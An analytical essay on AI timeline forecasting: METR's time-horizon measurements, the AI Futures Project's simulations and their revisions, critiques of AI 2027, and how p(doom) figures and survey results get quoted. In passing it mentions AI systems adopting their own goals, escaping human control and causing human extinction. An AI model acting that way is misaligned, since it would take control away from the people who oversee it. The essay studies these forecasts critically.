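METR has put a good deal of effort into correcting misreadings of its chart. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an AI works alone. AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The person is also new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't cover a day of an experienced engineer's work.

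The figure applies to one kind of work. METR's follow-up study found similar horizons in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for tasks in which an AI uses a computer by looking at the screen. METR's author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about 2 minutes. On a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and its model's success rate, though price should roughly track the hours a job takes. METR's author did not know why there was no relationship.

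A company can't tell from an AI's time horizon which tasks it can hand over. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Measuring the length of task an AI can complete with 99 percent reliability would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, which is more than METR has in total. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To estimate from a horizon how much an AI speeds up engineers, researchers would need records of how the engineers spend their time, including prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

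METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Companies train models heavily on problems that a program can check, as METR's tasks are, so the scores may overstate performance on other kinds of work. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

### The November 2026 update

By mid-2026 the suite no longer had enough hard tasks to measure the best models. In June METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the 38 hardest software tasks it had ready and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had sometimes misread subtle instructions and chosen poor measures of success.

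On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR estimated how long the new long tasks would take people, so the newest horizons depend more on judgment.

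*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. According to both news reports, METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but the original figure was seven. The change from seven to four is the main reason the extrapolated dates moved earlier.

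In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40. The old 7-month trend implied a little under 20 hours. If a working week means 40 hours, the result is at the upper edge of her range and about twice what the old trend implied. The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed, but progress was clearly faster than the old trend.

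Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for forecasts because AI would also have to choose which research to pursue to replace researchers, and a longer time horizon on checkable tasks doesn't show that it can.

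*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam (2026), compares such horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their own staff's work. For the best models on 1 September, Naam gave a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and is not a METR measurement. METR's own highest figure at 80 percent success in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, so the conversion implies that the time horizon doubled about every five weeks over the summer, far faster than any rate METR has reported. If it had doubled every 4.3 months, it would have been under 6 hours by September, about 30 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also lists the objection that some of the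 companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figures.

Even a 30-fold gap is almost five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 4.3 months, AI would reach a given task length in OpenAI's own work about 21 months after reaching it on the benchmark. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

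## Simulation models from AI 2027 to 2026

Extending the line on METR's chart leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project's simulations include this feedback and use ranges where a simple extrapolation uses single values. The project has revised its dates every few months and usually given reasons, so readers can often tell which changes came from new measurements and which from a change of mind.

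### From guessed ranges to a date

The project uses Monte Carlo simulation, a method based on random draws:

1. The forecaster gives each input a range, such as "probably between 2.5 and 9 months".
2. The computer draws one value at random from every range.
3. It runs the model with those values and records when the milestone arrives.
4. It repeats this many times and reports the spread of dates.

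The three-input uplift model of August 2026 makes a convenient example. The table shows five invented draws.

| Draw | Uplift today | Doubling time of (uplift minus 1) | Uplift needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 months | 30 | 47 months |
| 3 | 3 | 4 months | 15 | 11 months |
| 4 | 1.2 | 6 months | 20 | 39 months |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 months | 25 | 12 months |

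The median wait is 21 months and the mean is 26. The most likely date in such a simulation usually comes before the median date, because long waits are more spread out than short ones.

A million draws would give a more precise median but add no information about AI. The ranges and the rule that connects them are both judgments. The rule stays the same in every run unless the forecaster also assigns probabilities to several rules.

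### The model behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might automate coding early in 2027 and far surpass human abilities by the end of that year. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The specific events in the story are less likely than its timing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the goals that the AIs adopt in the story.

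Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the simulation that supported the date. It forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Their simpler method started from the time horizon at 80 percent success, which was then 15 minutes, and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought 10 years. Each gave roughly a 40 percent chance that the doubling time would stay constant and about the same chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last. The simulation then added a few months for the AI to become cheap and shortened the total time to account for AI's help with research.

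In June 2025 titotal, who is a computational physicist by profession, published a long critique of the model and its code. The main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The table shows the effect on the wait, without the adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research.

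| Starting horizon and target | Doublings | Wait with steady doublings | Wait on the accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic's target) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland's target) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve it adds only eight months. Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, too short for any useful program, adds another eight. The starting horizon was the best-measured input in the model, but it hardly affected the date on this curve. When a Reddit user ran the published code with a 15-nanosecond start, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs with steady doublings do depend on the starting point.

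The forecasters had little data to support the accelerating curve. One of their arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland removed the argument. Another was an intuition that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 was evidence of a speed-up, but it did not show which curve progress was following. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

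The model's feedback from AI research had a similar problem. Running the formula backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, which first forecast when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the code instead used a date range that each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The method then allowed about 18 months for time horizons to grow and added six further delays, such as the time AI needs to handle more complex codebases. The forecasters guessed the length of each delay, and their central values add up to 24.5 months, more than half of the 42.5-month total, not counting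 any speed-up from AI research.

The team shared a chart on social media that did not come from the simulation. Lifland had meant it to give a rough sense of the model. When he plotted simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that the chart did not represent them.

### The case for a "least bad" model

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and promised corrections, but they defended the forecast. They argued mainly that a timeline depends on several things nobody has measured, so leaving those out would not make the forecast more objective. They considered their model the "least bad" available. Publishing it showed readers where the dates in the story came from and let others criticise it or build a better one.

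The critique supports the argument for publishing, because nobody could have found the unused RE-Bench curve without the code. But the best of several models can still be inaccurate. One reader of the exchange argued that if the result is very sensitive to small changes and the forecaster picks the values that feel right, "you might as well draw the graph by hand". Another thought the forecasters had used the simulation to check their beliefs against known trends, not to form those beliefs. Lifland's account fits parts of both views. He said he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing opinion but probably had to some extent, and that the results had also changed his opinion.

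On that reading, the simulation shows that a superhuman coder by 2027 was compatible with the trends of early 2025, but it doesn't independently confirm the forecast.

Lifland had already revised the model when the critique appeared, replacing the fixed 10 percent with a range and modelling the research workforce in more detail. The medians moved to 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was roughly 25 to 40 percent. Titotal objected that the new version made acceleration more likely, with about a 90 percent chance that it would start at some point. Lifland replied that the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons, since an AI that can do 100-year tasks probably needs little extra skill for 1,000-year ones. He first wrote that the critique would not move his median significantly, then edited the sentence to say that it plausibly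 would.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025, the project replaced this simulation with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. Unlike the compute models it drew on, it simulates AI's contribution to AI research in detail. Lifland's median moved from 2030 to 2032, even though an Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder. The whole model had changed, so the later date can't be attributed to any single measurement.

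| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April 2026 both medians moved about 18 months earlier, and the AI Futures Project listed the causes:

| Change | Origin |
|---|---|
| Results from METR's new test suite, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Measured |
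| Doubling time of the time horizon cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland) | Chosen, close to METR's measured 4.3 |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs, at 80 percent success, cut from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo only) | Chosen, because Opus 4.6 impressed him |

A rough calculation with steady doublings shows how much each change affected Kokotajlo's date. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 1.2 hours at 80 percent success, so reaching 3 working years takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old rate and 49 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens this to 43 months. The faster doubling time accounts for about 18 of the 25 months saved, and the lower requirement for the rest. Lifland's forecast supports this, since it moved by a similar amount without a change in the requirement. Most of the April revision therefore came from METR's data, and a smaller part from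 Kokotajlo's impression of one model.

### Three ways to define the finish

Until August 2026 the model relied on time horizons to decide how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The forecasters had come to distrust this method because they didn't know what horizon was enough, or whether any finite horizon was. In the April discussion, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters had already written that a solid trend in coding uplift would be much better evidence than METR's trend, and that revenue might also work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added both. Each method needs a different judgment:

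- Time horizon: the forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder needs.
- Coding uplift: the forecaster chooses today's uplift and how fast it is growing. The model then calculates the ability level at which AI can do all coding tasks.
- Revenue: the forecaster chooses how much the leading AI company will earn when it has an Automated Coder. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

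Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters also adjusted this trend, assuming five- to sevenfold growth because they expected a slowdown. They then averaged the three methods, giving uplift the most weight.

The ranges around the August medians differ widely. Kokotajlo gave an 80 percent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 and a range from January 2027 to January 2050. Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070. The three largely agreed on how soon it could happen but disagreed on how long it might take if progress slows.

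### Where the uplift figures come from

Kokotajlo's three inputs to the simplified uplift model, which together gave May 2028, come from sources of very different quality.

He chose an uplift of 2 as a compromise between widely varying estimates. A METR study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour that goes into AI research, and the uplift for coding alone is probably higher. The table shows how much this choice changes the date if the other two inputs stay the same.

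| Uplift today | Source | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the METR study's range | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt, for all AI research labour | 24 months | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's choice | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 months | September 2027 |

The 33-month figure probably understates the delay for someone who believes the METR study, because the 5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys. A reader who thinks uplift is only 1.2 today must reject the staff's answers, and then has little reason to accept a growth rate based on them.

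Kokotajlo defended the surveys by arguing that staff may overestimate their uplift, but that this wouldn't affect the growth rate unless the bias was increasing. His own inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, with the gain above 1 doubling every 5 months. They imply an uplift of about 1.2 in September 2025, close to the 1.25 that staff reported, but only about 1.6 in April 2026, when staff reported 4. Either the overestimate had grown, or Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, was far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo corrected for Mythos, then lengthened the doubling time further out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland.

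In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts the size of the reported gains because the survey was informal, the heaviest users were overrepresented, and METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Todd also reports that Anthropic researchers' February estimates of the uplift from Opus 4.6 had a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5. The mean of uplift minus 1 is therefore 50 percent higher than the median, so the surveys' switch from a median to a geometric mean could exaggerate the growth.

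A survey published in May 2026 suggests slower growth. METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The increase over the first year implies a doubling time of about 7 months, which would give a wait of 29 months in the uplift model and a date in early 2029. The forecast increase implies a doubling time of about 20 months, which would give a wait of more than seven years and a date in late 2033. Respondents were estimating value, which METR expects to rise less than speed, and they may be poor at forecasting their own tools.

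The required uplift of 20 has the least data behind it. Kokotajlo set it below the full simulation's 32 because AI can complete coding tasks in less efficient ways than people do. A reader of the August post raised a more basic objection, that a speed-up measures how much AI helps a human, while an Automated Coder has to work without one. If AI does part of the work instantly and people do the rest, an uplift of 2 means that people still do half the work, and an uplift of 20 means that they do 5 percent. If AI never learned to do that last 5 percent, uplift would stop at 20 and the company would still need its engineers. The full simulation rules this out by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The forecasters consider the alternative unrealistic, but the uplift data can't confirm this.

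The full simulation also has to convert faster engineers into faster AI progress, which depends on computation and experiments as well as labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of how much faster staff would have to work for overall progress to double. Redwood estimates about 5 times, and it reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8 times. Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take ten times the uplift it observed implies about 40 times. If Anthropic is right, even very large gains in coding would bring later milestones forward only slightly.

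### What agreement between the methods shows

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three August methods gave nearly the same date. He wrote that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

Agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The same person chose the inputs to all three, and all three use the same simulation of how quickly AI ability grows. They differ only in how they set the level that an Automated Coder must reach. If the simulated growth is too slow or too fast, all three dates are wrong in the same direction.

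The forecasters acknowledged part of this in a footnote, saying they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's guesses about horizons, uplift and revenue fit together, but it is much weaker evidence that the shared date is right. The test would be stronger if a different person set the inputs for each method without having seen the others' dates.

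### Adjustments after the calculation

In August the three forecasters turned the simulation's dates into all-things-considered forecasts in different ways.

- Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier and narrowed the range slightly, because the three methods agreed and a comparison with AI 2027 gave a similar date.
- Lifland again moved his date later to allow for model mistakes and data shortages.
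- Halstead thought the simulation was too confident. It gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60 and 80 percent.

Lifland had a precedent for his adjustment. His earlier simulation had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had published 2030, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. One past success is weak evidence for a rule that unknown factors delay things. Halstead listed considerations on both sides. Early tests suggested that AI was already as good as human experts at choosing promising research directions, which would bring the date forward. Unreliable or misaligned AI might slow the growth in uplift, which would push it back. The adjustments are the forecasters' judgments about such points, and nobody can recalculate them from data.

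In August, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast progress as fast as is technically feasible because it finds this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Kokotajlo's November 2027 is therefore the date by which he sees a 50 percent chance of an Automated Coder if progress is that fast. A reader who accepts this but sees a 30 percent chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the chance to 10 percent, would get an overall chance of 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38 percent. Assuming the fastest feasible progress also makes the forecast harder to score, because if the date passes without an Automated Coder, people will have to decide whether a deliberate slowdown was the reason.

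### Grading AI 2027 against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checks how closely events are following the AI 2027 scenario. It gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 100 percent means that reality is on schedule and 50 percent means that it is moving half as fast. Averaged by category, the pace was between 58 and 66 percent, which the forecasters summarised as about 65 percent. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent, but they considered these figures a worse indicator.

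The scenario has an Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after it was published. If progress runs at 75 percent of that pace, the wait is 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2.3 years, which leads to mid-2027. At 58 percent the date is April 2028, and at 84 percent it is May 2027, so the choice of average alone moves the date by almost a year.

By August the estimate had risen from 65 percent to between 70 and 90 percent, which would put the arrival of an Automated Coder between March and October 2027. The rise does not reflect faster progress alone, because the forecasters had more data but had also changed their method. They had dropped old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, split coding uplift into separate public and internal figures, and left out a prediction about China's largest AI company for lack of data.

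The average also combines uneven results. In an earlier round of grading, the forecasters put coding uplift at 17 percent of what the scenario had implied by then, and company revenue at 80 percent. Uplift is the measure closest to what the forecast is about. It fell short partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began. Their largest error was on public attention to AI, measured by a survey that showed no increase. A reader objected that public attention doesn't belong in an estimate of technical progress, and Kokotajlo agreed that they perhaps should have left it out.

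The qualitative predictions were mixed too. The section on coding automation in early 2026 matched events well, but the mid-2026 section, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, did not. Kokotajlo still treats the comparison as a fourth method that supports the other three. The method assumes that the rest of the story has the right steps in the right order and that only the speed is uncertain, and the group using it also wrote the story.

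### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, METR, an outside group that had examined Anthropic's internal work, estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Kokotajlo's version of their August forecast, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the August model's forecast was too slow, even though its three methods agreed.

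All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI than keep the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, expected it around the end of 2028. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

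The forecasters reached the new dates partly by filtering the old simulation. They kept its input ranges but used only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and the median of those runs was February 2027. Because the August forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance, at most about one run in 25 passes the filter, and those runs use inputs from the far end of ranges that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. Filtering this way also means assuming that the model was right and its inputs merely landed in an unlikely place. Someone who had been 80 percent confident in the August model, and who thought the result had a 40 percent chance if the model was wrong, should now be only about 29 percent confident in it. The forecasters accept that the model went wrong somewhere but couldn't firmly conclude where.

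Their simpler extrapolations give later dates than the filtered model, from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extends a trend in AI's research judgment, one extends an Anthropic graph of how much of its research is automated, and one extends self-reported gains in staff productivity. These methods use some of the same company data, so they are not independent either.

Outsiders can't check the most important new input. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 1.7 figure also depends on which value in METR's range is converted. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7, while 80 percent of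 a 1.3-fold speed-up is only about 1.2.

Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings but is less comfortable doing so in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli argues that more computation for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration, so AI would account for less of it. Tadepalli also separates automating AI research from automating everything else. An AI that excels at AI research may still lack data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence on how long it would take to go from automating AI research to automating other work. This second objection weakens the forecast for all white-collar work but does not affect the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

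Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also argues that they should have made much of the revision months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster internal progress.

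## Personal estimates and what happens when numbers are quoted

A personal estimate is a probability or date that one person states without showing a method. Critics can look up and replace the inputs behind the AI Futures Project's dates, which they can't do with a personal estimate. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey didn't show a method either, but they all answered written questions. People who give a number in an interview or a social media post often don't define the event or set a deadline. People in the AI industry call the best-known kind of personal estimate p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

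### Where four estimates came from

Journalists often quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, as seeing a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. According to Macao News (2024), he gave this estimate for the next 30 years on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024. He argued that AI was developing much faster than he had expected, and that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He also wants stricter safety regulation, which is easier to argue for with a high figure.

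Hinton has given other figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as putting the chance at 10 percent within 20 years, in a sentence starting "If I were advising governments". In April 2024 he told an audience, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". The wording suggests that the lower figure was what he thought suitable for officials and the higher one was his own view. Anyone who quotes only one of these figures is choosing between estimates that differ at least fivefold.

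Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his 25 percent estimate on stage in Washington on 17 September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when the interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Axios reports no deadline and no definition of "badly". The two figures add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome, so he was either speaking loosely or sorting a wide range of futures into two groups. His company builds the technology he was warning about, but that doesn't show which way his number might be biased, because a warning could make Anthropic look like the careful choice or prompt lawmakers to restrict its products.

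Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, defines his event much more clearly. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. To meet Legg's test, a system must pass on all such tasks, and teams of people with full access to it must then fail to find a weak point after months of searching. If the search also has to finish before 2028, the system must exist by about mid-2027.

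In September 2026 Legg still put the chance at 50 percent, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. He also rejected claims by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had already arrived. By 25 November he had moved to "over 50 percent", with 65 percent as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). To move from 50 to 65 percent, he must have judged the news of those ten weeks almost twice as likely if minimal AGI arrives in time as if it doesn't (65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9). The change is larger if his earlier "by 2028" included the year 2028. Google competes with OpenAI, so Legg has an interest in who declares AGI first, but his 50 percent estimate predates OpenAI's claim.

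Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave the estimate that brought p(doom) to a mass audience. In September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a post that drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger replied that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. GDN Online also reports that he called the risk from existing models low, worried that AI might soon improve itself, and did not explain how extinction would happen.

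Anthropic was then weeks away from an initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw the post as either a communications blunder or a calculated use of fear as marketing. Both readings concern Hubinger's motives for posting and are not evidence about whether 10 percent is right.

### What a bare number can tell a reader

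Several writers responded to Hubinger's post by criticizing p(doom) itself. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes it as making up a number when there are too many considerations to hold in one's head. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that "10 percent" sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. They are right that the figure doesn't come from a measurement. Axios misleadingly wrote that researchers "calculate" the risk, though neither Hubinger nor Amodei presented a calculation.

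A bare number can still be more informative than a description in words. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", which could mean 2 percent or 40. Amodei's estimate of 25 percent at least rules out one in a thousand. Small differences between such numbers mean much less. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, so one speaker's 10 percent and another's 20 may reflect the same belief.

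Personal estimates are also good evidence about who is worried. AI Impacts points out that people used to say nobody working in AI fears extinction. A few sincere statements from senior staff refute that, even if every number in them is badly wrong.

Changes in one person's estimate can also be informative if the event being forecast stays the same. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares repeated forecasts of AGI. Everyone in its comparison who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved the date earlier. They were reacting to much the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. FutureSearch also observes that the most famous people in AI rarely make specific predictions and seldom update the ones they make.

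### "Half of AI researchers"

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. Katja Grace, who led the survey, thought an older question about "extremely bad" outcomes was ambiguous about how bad they had to be, so she added two questions that named extinction (Grace, 2022). AI Impacts put these to random subsets of respondents. A fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023), gives the number of people who answered each question.

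| 2022 question | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | Under half |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 81 people (50%) |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 559 | 5% | 48% |

The "about half" claim rests on the second row. Sundin's count and AI Impacts' median don't quite match, because if exactly half the answers were below 10 percent, the median would normally be slightly below 10. A difference of one or two respondents would explain the mismatch, and "about half" would still hold.

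The relevant response rate is the 17 percent who took the survey, because most of them never saw the question. Sundin's main objection, that 162 people out of 4,271 is a response rate of 4 percent, misreads this design. The small group adds only ordinary sampling error. With 162 answers, a result of 50 percent could have come from a true share between about 42 and 58 percent. When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023, 661 people answered and 51 percent of them gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

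The number therefore held up, but the event it described changed as people quoted it. Respondents gave a probability for extinction or severe disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI. Grace's own announcement already described the new questions as being about human extinction. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made the figure a main argument of a popular talk. His website says that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". This wording leaves out disempowerment, so it counts futures in which people survive without power as extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark then wrote in Time that half of the field puts the risk of AI "causing human extinction" at 10 percent or more. His wording covers every way AI could cause extinction, including people using AI to kill. AI Impacts had asked a different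 question about AI advances in general, and fewer than half of the people who answered it gave 10 percent or more.

Sundin's objection to the choice of question is stronger. Harris and Tegmark quoted the question with the higher median, and other results from the same survey would have left a different impression. A quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes no chance. On the same question, 110 people gave an "extremely good" outcome at least even odds, while only 50 people did so for an "extremely bad" one.

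By 2023 the survey had reached a large audience. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations, five of them in The New York Times and others in Bloomberg, Vox, The Economist and Politico.

### The 23 percent after its correction

The Forecasting Research Institute's report now describes the LEAP panel's 23 percent as a predicted share of panelists' votes, not as the chance of rapid progress. The correction followed criticism in titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

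A later summary by the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger uses the corrected wording in its section on the speed of progress. But when he later compares the panel with industry leaders, he writes that experts see "only a 23% chance that the world will closely mirror" the rapid scenario. This repeats the original error and adds another. Panelists will choose whichever of three scenarios fits best, so they could choose "rapid" even if the world resembled it only loosely. The corrected report allows for this with the phrase "most closely mirrors", but Wladawsky-Berger's wording leaves out "most". Yarrow Bouchard, the reader who first noticed the original error, had complained separately that the institute first reported the figure without this "best match" condition.

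In an undated article, Victoria Bazir writes that experts are "putting 23% odds on rapid AI progress" by 2030. Phrases like this are shorter and easier to understand than the corrected sentence, which partly explains why writers keep using them. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about timelines for the rapid scenario, so writers who want the experts' view of it no longer need the 23% figure.

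### A date in a White House consultation

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for the government's AI Action Plan, in which it wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This is Anthropic's forecast, though a reader who finds it in a government record might mistake it for an official estimate. Anthropic was advising the government on policy, and a date less than two years away makes any advice more urgent.

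Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* traces the forecast through Anthropic's submission, which credits *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The citation therefore adds no independent evidence. The definition of powerful AI also changed slightly, from smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields in the essay to matching or exceeding one in the submission. The essay's definition also includes working alone on tasks that take weeks and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

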